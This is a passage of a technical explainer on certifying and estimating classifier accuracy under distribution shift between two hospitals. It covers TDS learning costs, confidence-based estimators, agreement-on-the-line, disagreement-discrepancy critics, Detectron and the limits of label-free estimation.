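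1. Draw m *reference records* from each hospital. Each reference patient z defines one feature, K(x, z), so every patient x now has 2m features.
2. Using A's reference records and their labels, fit a weighted sum of features by least squares, with a limit on its size. Clipping this sum gives h.
3. Draw fresh *verification records* from each hospital. Reject if any of B's records, reference or verification, lies outside A's ball.
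4. For each hospital, compute a 2m × 2m matrix that contains the average product of every pair of features over the verification records.
5. Find the weighted sum of features whose average square is largest at B relative to A. Reject if this ratio is noticeably above 1. Otherwise, accept and return h.

Step 5 is an eigenvalue problem, which takes time polynomial in m.

Why does B contribute reference records if they have no labels? Let f* be the network that attains λ. A classical result, the *representer theorem*, shows that some weighted sum of the 2m features is close to f* on both sets of reference records. With features from A alone, this might fail at B. The learner can't compute the weights, since it has no test labels, but it doesn't need to. The difference between h before clipping and this sum is again a weighted sum of the features, and step 5 covers them all. Up to small errors,

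```
distance between h and f* at B
  ≤ distance between h and f* at A
  ≤ training loss of h + training loss of f*
  ≤ opt + training loss of f*
```

where distance means the root mean squared difference. Adding the test loss of f* gives opt + λ + ε.

### Why the comparison is relative

Comparing the two matrices entry by entry would miss dangerous shifts. Suppose one feature is x₁ and another is x₁ + 0.001x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero. At A, x₁ and x₂ both have variance 1, and at B the variance of x₂ is 4. The two matrices differ by only three parts in a million. But subtracting the first feature from the second and multiplying by 1,000 gives x₂, whose average square is four times as large at B. The fitted weights may well be as large as 1,000, because step 2 limits the size of the whole sum, not the individual weights. The relative test finds the ratio of 4 and rejects.

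A relative test can also reject when nothing has changed. Suppose that at both hospitals, one measurement is 1 for one patient in a million and 0 for everyone else. In a million verification records from each hospital, A might have one such patient and B two. The ratio would then be 2, or infinite if A had none.

Completeness therefore needs an assumption that excludes features of this kind. A distribution is *hypercontractive* if there is a constant C such that, for every polynomial p of degree ℓ and every whole number t,

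average of p(x)^(2t) ≤ (Ct)^(2ℓt) · (average of p(x)²)^t.

The condition means that no low-degree polynomial can get most of its average square from a few very rare patients. For the rare measurement, the average of p⁴ is a million times the square of the average of p², so C would have to be large. Log-concave distributions and uniform yes-or-no answers satisfy the condition with a moderate constant. Given hypercontractivity, both matrices have small relative error once there are enough verification records. The verification records must be fresh because the features depend on the reference records.

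An ordinary learner for the same networks needs only bounded inputs. Certification may require some extra assumption, since Klivans and colleagues showed that even halfspaces with a margin are hard for TDS learners that must handle every training distribution.

### What it costs

The table gives the running times when the sizes of the weights are constants. k is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer, and t is now the depth, which is one more than the number of hidden layers. "Bounded" means hypercontractive inputs within a ball of radius one. "Subgaussian" means the tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

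| Class | Bounded training inputs | Subgaussian training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, sigmoid | poly(d, M, 1/ε) | d^(poly(k log(M/ε))) |
| Single ReLU | poly(d, M) · 2^(O(1/ε)) | d^(poly(log M/ε)) |
| Depth t, sigmoid | poly(d, M) · 2^(O((log 1/ε)^(t−1))) | d^(poly(k log M · (log 1/ε)^(t−1))) |
| Depth t, any 1-Lipschitz activations | poly(d, M) · 2^(Õ(k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε)) | d^(poly(k · 2^(t−1) · log M/ε)) |

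In the last row, each neuron may have its own activation, which the learner does not need as input. The proof treats the network as one Lipschitz function of k numbers, so the polynomial's degree grows with the width k and with 1/ε.

Sigmoid networks require less computation because polynomials can approximate them layer by layer. A sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1, so only the first layer's polynomial must cover a range that depends on R. But the polynomials' degrees multiply across layers, so each extra layer multiplies the exponent by another factor of log(1/ε).

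The next table shows the second factor of each bound for bounded inputs. Constants are set to one, logarithms are base two, and the hidden logarithmic factors are left out.

| Class | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, sigmoid | 10 | 100 |
| Two hidden layers, sigmoid | 2,100 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Three hidden layers, sigmoid | 10¹¹ | 10⁸⁸ |
| Single ReLU | 1,024 | 10³⁰ |
| One hidden layer, 2 Lipschitz neurons | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷⁰ |
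| One hidden layer, 10 Lipschitz neurons | 10¹⁹⁰ | 10¹⁹⁰⁴ |

For a single ReLU at ε = 0.01, the factor 2^(1/ε) takes as long as 2^d did for d = 100, about 40 trillion years. It remains polynomial in d only if ε is at least of order 1/log d, which is about 0.15 for d = 100. (The paper's introduction prints this inequality the other way round.)

Most of the running time comes from the difficulty of learning itself, not from certification. For bounded inputs, the running times match the best known ones for ordinary learning with noisy labels. For Gaussian inputs, statistical query (SQ) lower bounds show that ordinary learning of a single ReLU requires a running time whose exponent is polynomial in 1/ε.

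A polynomial bound can still be impractical, even in the first row. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, degree one and every other parameter of the proof set to 1, the test must reject if the ratio in step 5 exceeds 1.0002. The paper's formulas then require about 30,000 reference records from each hospital and more than 10¹⁹ verification records.

The limits on the weights are just as restrictive. The running time for one hidden layer of sigmoids is polynomial in 1/ε, but the exponent grows in proportion to the size of the first layer's weights. This is expected because a sigmoid with large weights rises so steeply that it is almost a halfspace. With two hidden layers, the exponent is also proportional to the sum of the absolute weights in all later layers. A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others, with weights averaging 0.03 in absolute value, has a sum of 30,000.

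The kernel test rejects the whole test set if even one of B's sampled records lies outside A's ball, so a single typing error can cause a rejection. The tolerant learners that solve this problem, including the 2026 filter of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, are for binary labels.

### A network that A has already trained

The 2025 algorithm fits and returns its own polynomial, so the theorem does not directly apply to a network g that A has trained by *gradient descent*, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. At most, g helps to interpret the bound, because its training loss is an upper limit on opt if g respects the limits on the weights.

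An indirect bound does follow from the triangle inequality. B can run both g and the certified h on its own records and measure how much they differ, which requires no labels. Then

test loss of g ≤ test loss of h + root mean squared difference between g and h at B.

If h has a certified loss of at most three days and g differs from h by half a day, then g's loss is at most three and a half days, plus a margin for sampling error. But B must first be able to run the learner for h.

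For a network that outputs one of two labels, B can instead use the 2024 Chow parameter test of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, which works for any classifier. In the version that Stavropoulos states, the test needs only query access to the network, meaning B can get its prediction on any input. A vendor could keep the weights secret, but B would still need sample inputs from the training distribution.

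The certified limit is still the training error plus λ + ε, but λ is measured for a simple class such as halfspaces, not for networks. If the network is wrong on 1% of patients at both hospitals, while the best halfspace is wrong on 10% at each, then λ can be as high as 20%, and the bound is 21% + ε. The gap between the bound and the network's real error grows as the network improves relative to the simple class.

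The size of typical inputs is another problem. A small 28 × 28 image has 784 pixel values, which give about 16 billion monomials of degree at most 4. The degree needed for halfspaces at ε = 0.1 is far higher than 4.

In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) study a different problem, estimating the test average of an unknown bounded function f from its values on training inputs and from unlabelled test inputs. Their method could also apply to a given network if f(x) is the network's squared error on patient x, since the test average of f is then the square of the network's test loss. This would require no knowledge of how the network works. But if f can be any bounded function, the estimate can be reliable only where the two populations overlap, and B would have to establish that overlap separately.

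As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply any of these ideas to a trained network on a shifted test set. Nor does anyone appear to have published an implementation of a TDS test or an experiment with one. The 2025 paper on networks and Stavropoulos's November 2026 paper are both entirely theoretical. It is therefore unknown how often such a test would accept data after a real change of hospital, such as the move from Duke's breast images to Emory's.

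## How well can accuracy be estimated without a certificate?

Many methods simpler than TDS learning estimate how often a trained network is right about unlabelled test data. Researchers have tried them on hundreds of networks. The methods work with networks of any size, but they come without a proof that the estimate is close.

### Average confidence

A classification network gives every possible label a raw score. The *softmax* function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest is the network's *confidence* in its prediction. A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when its confidence is 0.8, its prediction is correct for about 80% of patients. If the network were calibrated at hospital B, B could estimate the network's accuracy there by averaging its confidence over B's patients.

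Hospital A can improve calibration by *temperature scaling*, which divides all the raw scores by one constant chosen on held-out labelled records. But the constant is fitted to A's patients, and confidence can stay high where A has no data. Suppose training on the first picture produced a network that computes rule f and grows more confident with a patient's distance from the line. The patient at (3, 0) is 2.1 from the line, so the network's confidence is high. If g is the true rule, the prediction is wrong for this patient and for all of B's other patients.

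Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested several estimators on 11 image datasets. With ordinary training methods, average confidence also overstated accuracy there, in 88% of cases and by 12 percentage points on average, even after temperature scaling.

### Thresholded confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* proposes *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which counts confident predictions instead of averaging confidence. A chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of its held-out patients above the threshold equals the network's accuracy on those patients. B's estimate of the network's accuracy is the share of its own patients above the same threshold.

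Suppose the network is right about 80% of A's held-out patients, its average confidence there is 0.875, and 80% of those patients have a confidence above 0.80. The threshold is then 0.80. B has ten patients, with these confidences:

0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.92, 0.88, 0.83, 0.78, 0.74, 0.66, 0.57

Six are above the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 60%. Average confidence gives 83%, which is higher than A's accuracy of 80%. A third method, *difference of confidences*, subtracts the 4.5-point drop in average confidence from A's accuracy and gives 75.5%. B would need labels to find out which estimate is closest.

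The paper analyses one kind of shift for which ATC estimates accuracy exactly. A classifier uses one reliable feature and one shortcut, a feature that usually points to the correct label but is sometimes wrong. Suppose the shortcut is wrong for 10% of A's patients, and the classifier misclassifies about half of these. All of its errors come from this group, as do the 5% of patients below the threshold. If the shortcut is wrong for 40% of B's patients, the error and the share below the threshold both rise to 20%. But if the reliable feature also has a narrower range at B, ATC can overestimate the accuracy.

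### Disagreement between two training runs

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data but with different random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The share of unlabelled test inputs on which two networks disagreed was close to the error of either one. Two networks that both have error e could in principle disagree on any share of the inputs from 0 to 2e. On small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and house numbers (SVHN), the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement.

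Calibration explains the match, but it is the calibration of the whole collection of possible training runs. Suppose 80% of runs label a certain kind of patient +. Two random runs disagree about such a patient with probability

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

If 80% of these patients really are +, a randomly chosen run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%.

Those experiments involved no distribution shift. The researchers also trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on a large photo collection, the match held approximately for all but three pairs of styles. One exception was training on photographs and testing on sketches.

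Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when the estimate is most needed at B. Checking calibration at B would require labels. In the worst case, all runs learn the same wrong shortcut, so they never disagree and the estimated error is zero.

The table shows the ATC paper's average estimation errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The ATC column uses the entropy of all the softmax outputs instead of the largest output.

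| Training data and shift | Average confidence | Two runs | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected test images | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images, natural shift | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Handwritten digits, digits from other sources | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Photographs of objects, new subtypes of each class | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

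In the last row, the labels stay the same but the test images show kinds of object absent from training, as when a hospital's patients have an unfamiliar form of a known disease. ATC is still the best of the three, but its estimates are off by 18 points on average, which is too much for B to rely on them.

### Agreement on a line

B can learn more from a larger collection of networks. For many shifts, plotting each network's accuracy on the original data against its accuracy on the shifted data gives nearly a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the rates at which pairs of networks agree often follow almost the same line. B can compute agreement without labels, so it can estimate the line from agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy on the shifted data.

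The line appears after a *probit transform*, which replaces each percentage with the corresponding point on the Gaussian scale, for example 50% with 0 and 95% with 1.645. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, the agreements gave a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original data, the prediction is

0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205,

which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

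The full method also uses the agreements of the particular network in question. Its average errors, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Shift | Do agreements lie on a line? | Agreement on a line | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | yes | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another new test set | yes | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2, new photographs | yes | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | yes | 1.3 | 1.5 |
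| Cancer tissue from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | no | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras in other places | no | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Unlike the confidence methods, this one has a warning sign that needs no labels. If the agreements do not lie close to a line, B should not trust the prediction. The method needs at least three networks, although these can be snapshots from a single training run. For other classifiers, such as random forests, the agreement line and the accuracy line do not match. Nobody has proved that they must match for neural networks, and the warning sign is also based on observation rather than proof.

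The cancer tissue dataset is the benchmark most similar to the two-hospital case, and it is one of the two benchmarks on which the linear relationship does not hold.

### Training a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg aim for an upper limit on the error instead of a best guess. They train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the network h on A's records and disagree with it on B's. The *disagreement discrepancy* between h and a critic c is

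Δ(h, c) = P_test[h(x) ≠ c(x)] − P_train[h(x) ≠ c(x)].

If the true labelling rule y* is the same at both hospitals, the definition gives an exact identity:

test error of h = training error of h + Δ(h, y*).

B does not know y*, so Rosenfeld and Garg substitute the critic. With n_A held-out labelled records from A, n_B records from B and probability at least 1 − δ, their bound is

test error of h ≤ measured error at A + measured Δ(h, c) + √((n_A + 4n_B) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_A n_B)).

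Suppose h is wrong about 2% of A's patients, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of patients at A and 13% at B. With 1,000 records from each hospital and δ = 0.01, the bound is 2% + 12% + 10.7% = 24.7%. With 10,000 records each, it falls to 17.4%.

The bound is only "almost" provable because it assumes that Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, c), meaning that h looks at least as bad when judged against the critic as it does against the true rule. The argument for this assumption is that the critic is trained to make h look bad, while the true rule is not chosen for that purpose. In the first picture, if training produced g as the critic, it would agree with f on all of A's patients and disagree on all of B's, so the bound would correctly be 100%.

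The maximum of Δ(h, c) over a set of critics is the localized discrepancy of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, with that set as the neighbourhood of h. A TDS test bounds this maximum from above. A trained critic gives only a lower bound on it, so a poor search produces an error bound that is too low. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that their assumption is equivalent to the error bound, apart from sampling error, so B cannot check either without knowing whether the other holds.

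Their experiments used critics that were linear functions of the network's *logits* (its raw scores) or of its *features* (the outputs of its last hidden layer), with δ = 0.01. An estimate "holds" in the table if the true error is no higher than the estimated error.

| Method | Average error, in points | Holds, ordinary training | Holds, domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 2% |
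| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 18% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 75% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 100% |

The second column is for ordinary training. ATC is designed to estimate the true value, so even an ideal version would hold only about half the time. It holds in 30% of cases, so it is usually too optimistic. Adding a safety margin does not solve the problem. When Rosenfeld and Garg tuned such margins on all but one dataset, the adjusted methods missed the desired reliability on the remaining dataset and had larger average errors than the critic method.

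*Domain-adversarial training* adjusts a network's features until a classifier can hardly tell A's records from B's. The critic then has few differences between the two sets of records to use, even if the labels of B's patients are wrong. The researchers predicted this failure from their assumption.

### Better critics, or bolder ones

Where the hospitals' patients overlap, the critic is trained to agree with h on A's records and disagree with it on similar records from B. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, give less weight to disagreement about patients at B who resemble A's. They also assume that, in the overlap, h is wrong no more often at B than at A. With ordinary training and critics on logits, the average error in estimated accuracy fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the bound held in 93.4% of cases, down from 98.9%. In the same comparison, ATC had an average error of 6.6 points, and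 its estimate held as a bound in 29% of cases.

Another problem is that training cannot directly maximize the number of disagreements, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged. Researchers use a smooth substitute instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two labels, two common substitutes can produce the wrong critic even with unlimited data.

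One of these substitutes rewards the critic for spreading its probability evenly over all labels other than h's. Suppose there are five labels, and a certain kind of patient is half as common at A as at B. The critic should disagree with h on these patients, because that adds more disagreement at B than at A. But the critic minimizes the loss by giving h's label a probability of 1/3 and each of the other four 1/6. Its top label is then h's, so it agrees with h.

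Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that penalizes only the probability of h's label. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, it yielded a larger discrepancy than the old loss almost 80% of the time. But when they set the allowed failure probability δ to a small value, the bounds failed more often than δ with both losses. In the earlier experiments, the bounds had failed at a rate of δ or less.

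### An alarm from ten patients

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use critics to raise an alarm instead of estimating the error. Their method, Detectron, adapts the 2020 PQ algorithm Rejectron, which also searches for rules that fit A's labels but conflict with h at B. It has three steps:

1. Take a small set of fresh patients from A and train up to five critics in turn. Each must fit A's training labels while disagreeing with h on those patients in the small set about whom no earlier critic disagreed. Record the share on which any critic disagrees.
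2. Repeat this 100 times with different sets, to see how much disagreement arises without a shift.
3. Do the same with B's patients. Raise the alarm if the share is higher than in 95% of the runs at A.

Detectron weights each of B's n records by 1/(n + 1), so all of B's records together count for less than one of A's. Rejectron copies A's records instead.

A second version compares the entropy of the critics' combined predictions. The table gives its detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate.

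| Shift | 10 test records | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| Cancer tissue from other hospitals | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart disease records from other health systems | 45% | 88% | 100% |

With ten tissue images, the best competing method detected the hospital shift in 42% of trials. So this shift was easy to detect, even though the accuracy estimates failed on it.

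The absence of an alarm from Detectron is much less informative than an alarm. With ten records, it missed the CIFAR-10.1 shift in nearly two thirds of trials. The 5% rate limits false alarms, much as completeness does for a TDS learner, but Detectron has no counterpart to soundness. It can also miss harmful shifts when h comes from too limited a class of models, because the critics come from the same class.

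Marchant and colleagues' loss improved Detectron on the heart disease data with five severity levels. With samples of ten records, the probability that a shifted sample scores above an unshifted one rose from 0.82 to 0.91. Another successor, D3M, introduced in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), monitors a deployed model without needing training data during monitoring. It has statistical guarantees under certain assumptions, but its detection rates vary more from run to run.

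### Which estimator leads in 2026?

FRAP had the lowest average error in a June 2026 comparison. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present the method in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, where they argue that estimates based only on a network's own outputs inherit its biases. FRAP therefore also uses CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions. It rescales CLIP's label probabilities to resemble the network's, combines the two sets and measures how well the network's predictions match the combination. It then converts these matches into an error estimate, using a threshold chosen on labelled data from the original source.

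FRAP's average error was 6.53 points, against 6.72 for the runner-up, COTT, which thresholds the cost of rearranging the network's predictions to match a reference distribution of labels. FRAP was best on only 6 of 18 datasets. Switching its outside model to SigLIP raised its error to 7.32 points, an increase larger than its lead over COTT. The listed baselines do not include agreement on a line or the critic methods.

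Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 scores by how closely they track accuracy across many test sets. The most robust was the *nuclear norm*, which is the sum of the singular values of a matrix whose rows are the softmax outputs for each test input. It is high when predictions are confident and spread over many labels, so it helps expose a network that confidently gives nearly everyone the same label. But if nearly everyone at B really has the same disease, a correct network would also get a low score, and the researchers warn that such scores may fail when the classes are severely unbalanced.

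A score that tracks accuracy still has to be converted into a percentage. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on many labelled examples of shifts and the accuracies that resulted, then applies it to new models. This works only to the extent that the new shift resembles the earlier ones.

*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) used large language models to predict where a smaller text classifier would be wrong. These predictions ranked 15 domains by the classifier's accuracy better than measures of drift did. The ranking was more reliable when the true accuracies were far apart and when the language model's predictions matched the classifier's actual failures, but B needs labels to check either condition.

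Language models can also make the predictions themselves. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) studied them on 316 tasks from 31 tabular datasets, without giving them any labelled examples. The distribution of a model's predictions on unlabelled data was a strong signal of how well it would do on a task.

### One dataset, two error rates

No improvement can make these methods right about every shift. The ATC paper proves this with two situations that produce the same data but different errors. Here is a version with a medical test.

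At A, half the patients are ill. The test is positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, and the classifier labels a patient ill when the test is positive. Its error is 20%. At B, 36% of patients test positive, compared with 60% at A. There are two simple explanations:

| What stayed the same? | Share of B's patients who are ill | Error at B |
|---|---|---|
| How often the ill and the healthy test positive (*label shift*) | 10% | 28% |
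| How often each test result means illness (covariate shift) | 35% | 17% |

Any estimator must give the same answer in both cases, so it is off by 5.5 points or more in at least one of them, however many records B has. Its answer also cannot show whether the error went up or down.

If B knows which explanation is right, it can reweight A's labelled records to match its own population and get the correct error. Under covariate shift, this also requires A to have every kind of patient that B has. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on these estimates has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the change comes from. In practice, the population and data quality may change together.

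### Estimates compared with certificates

A TDS learner cannot distinguish the two explanations either, and its bound accounts for them only through the unknown joint error λ. Certificates therefore also depend on λ being small, which B cannot check, but if it is small, they cover every change in the inputs.

| Method | What B gets | When it is reliable | Warning without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
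| ATC | estimated accuracy | the share of low-confidence inputs changes in step with the error | none |
| Agreement on a line | estimated accuracy | agreement and accuracy follow the same line | agreements far from a line |
| Critic | upper limit on the error | the critic makes h look at least as bad as the truth does | partial, from how the critic trains |
| Detectron | alarm or silence | alarms: only 5% of runs without a shift raise one | none after silence |
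| TDS learner | classifier with an error limit, or rejection | known training distribution, suitable class, small λ | rejection |

A hospital that ran Detectron every week without any shift would get two or three false alarms a year.

The estimates have a great practical advantage: people have tested them on the kinds of network that hospitals use. For a modest shift, such as newly collected photographs of familiar objects, an error of one to four points is small enough to compare models or decide where to look for problems. But the same methods have missed by 10 or 20 points on unfamiliar subtypes, and the output looks the same in both cases, so B can learn little about its own shift from a benchmark average.

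When its assumptions hold, a TDS learner wrongly accepts with probability at most δ, but the fast learners cover only simple classes such as halfspaces. For most trained networks, B currently cannot obtain a certificate and can only get an estimate, which may be wrong.

Labels from even a few of B's patients would change this choice. FRAP's average error of 6.5 points is about what B would get by labelling 40 randomly chosen patients and counting the mistakes, which works under any shift. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reduces the number of labels needed for language and multimodal models. It uses another model's uncertainty to choose which examples experts should label, while keeping the estimate unbiased. On average, it needed 22.9% fewer expert labels than uniform random sampling for the same precision.
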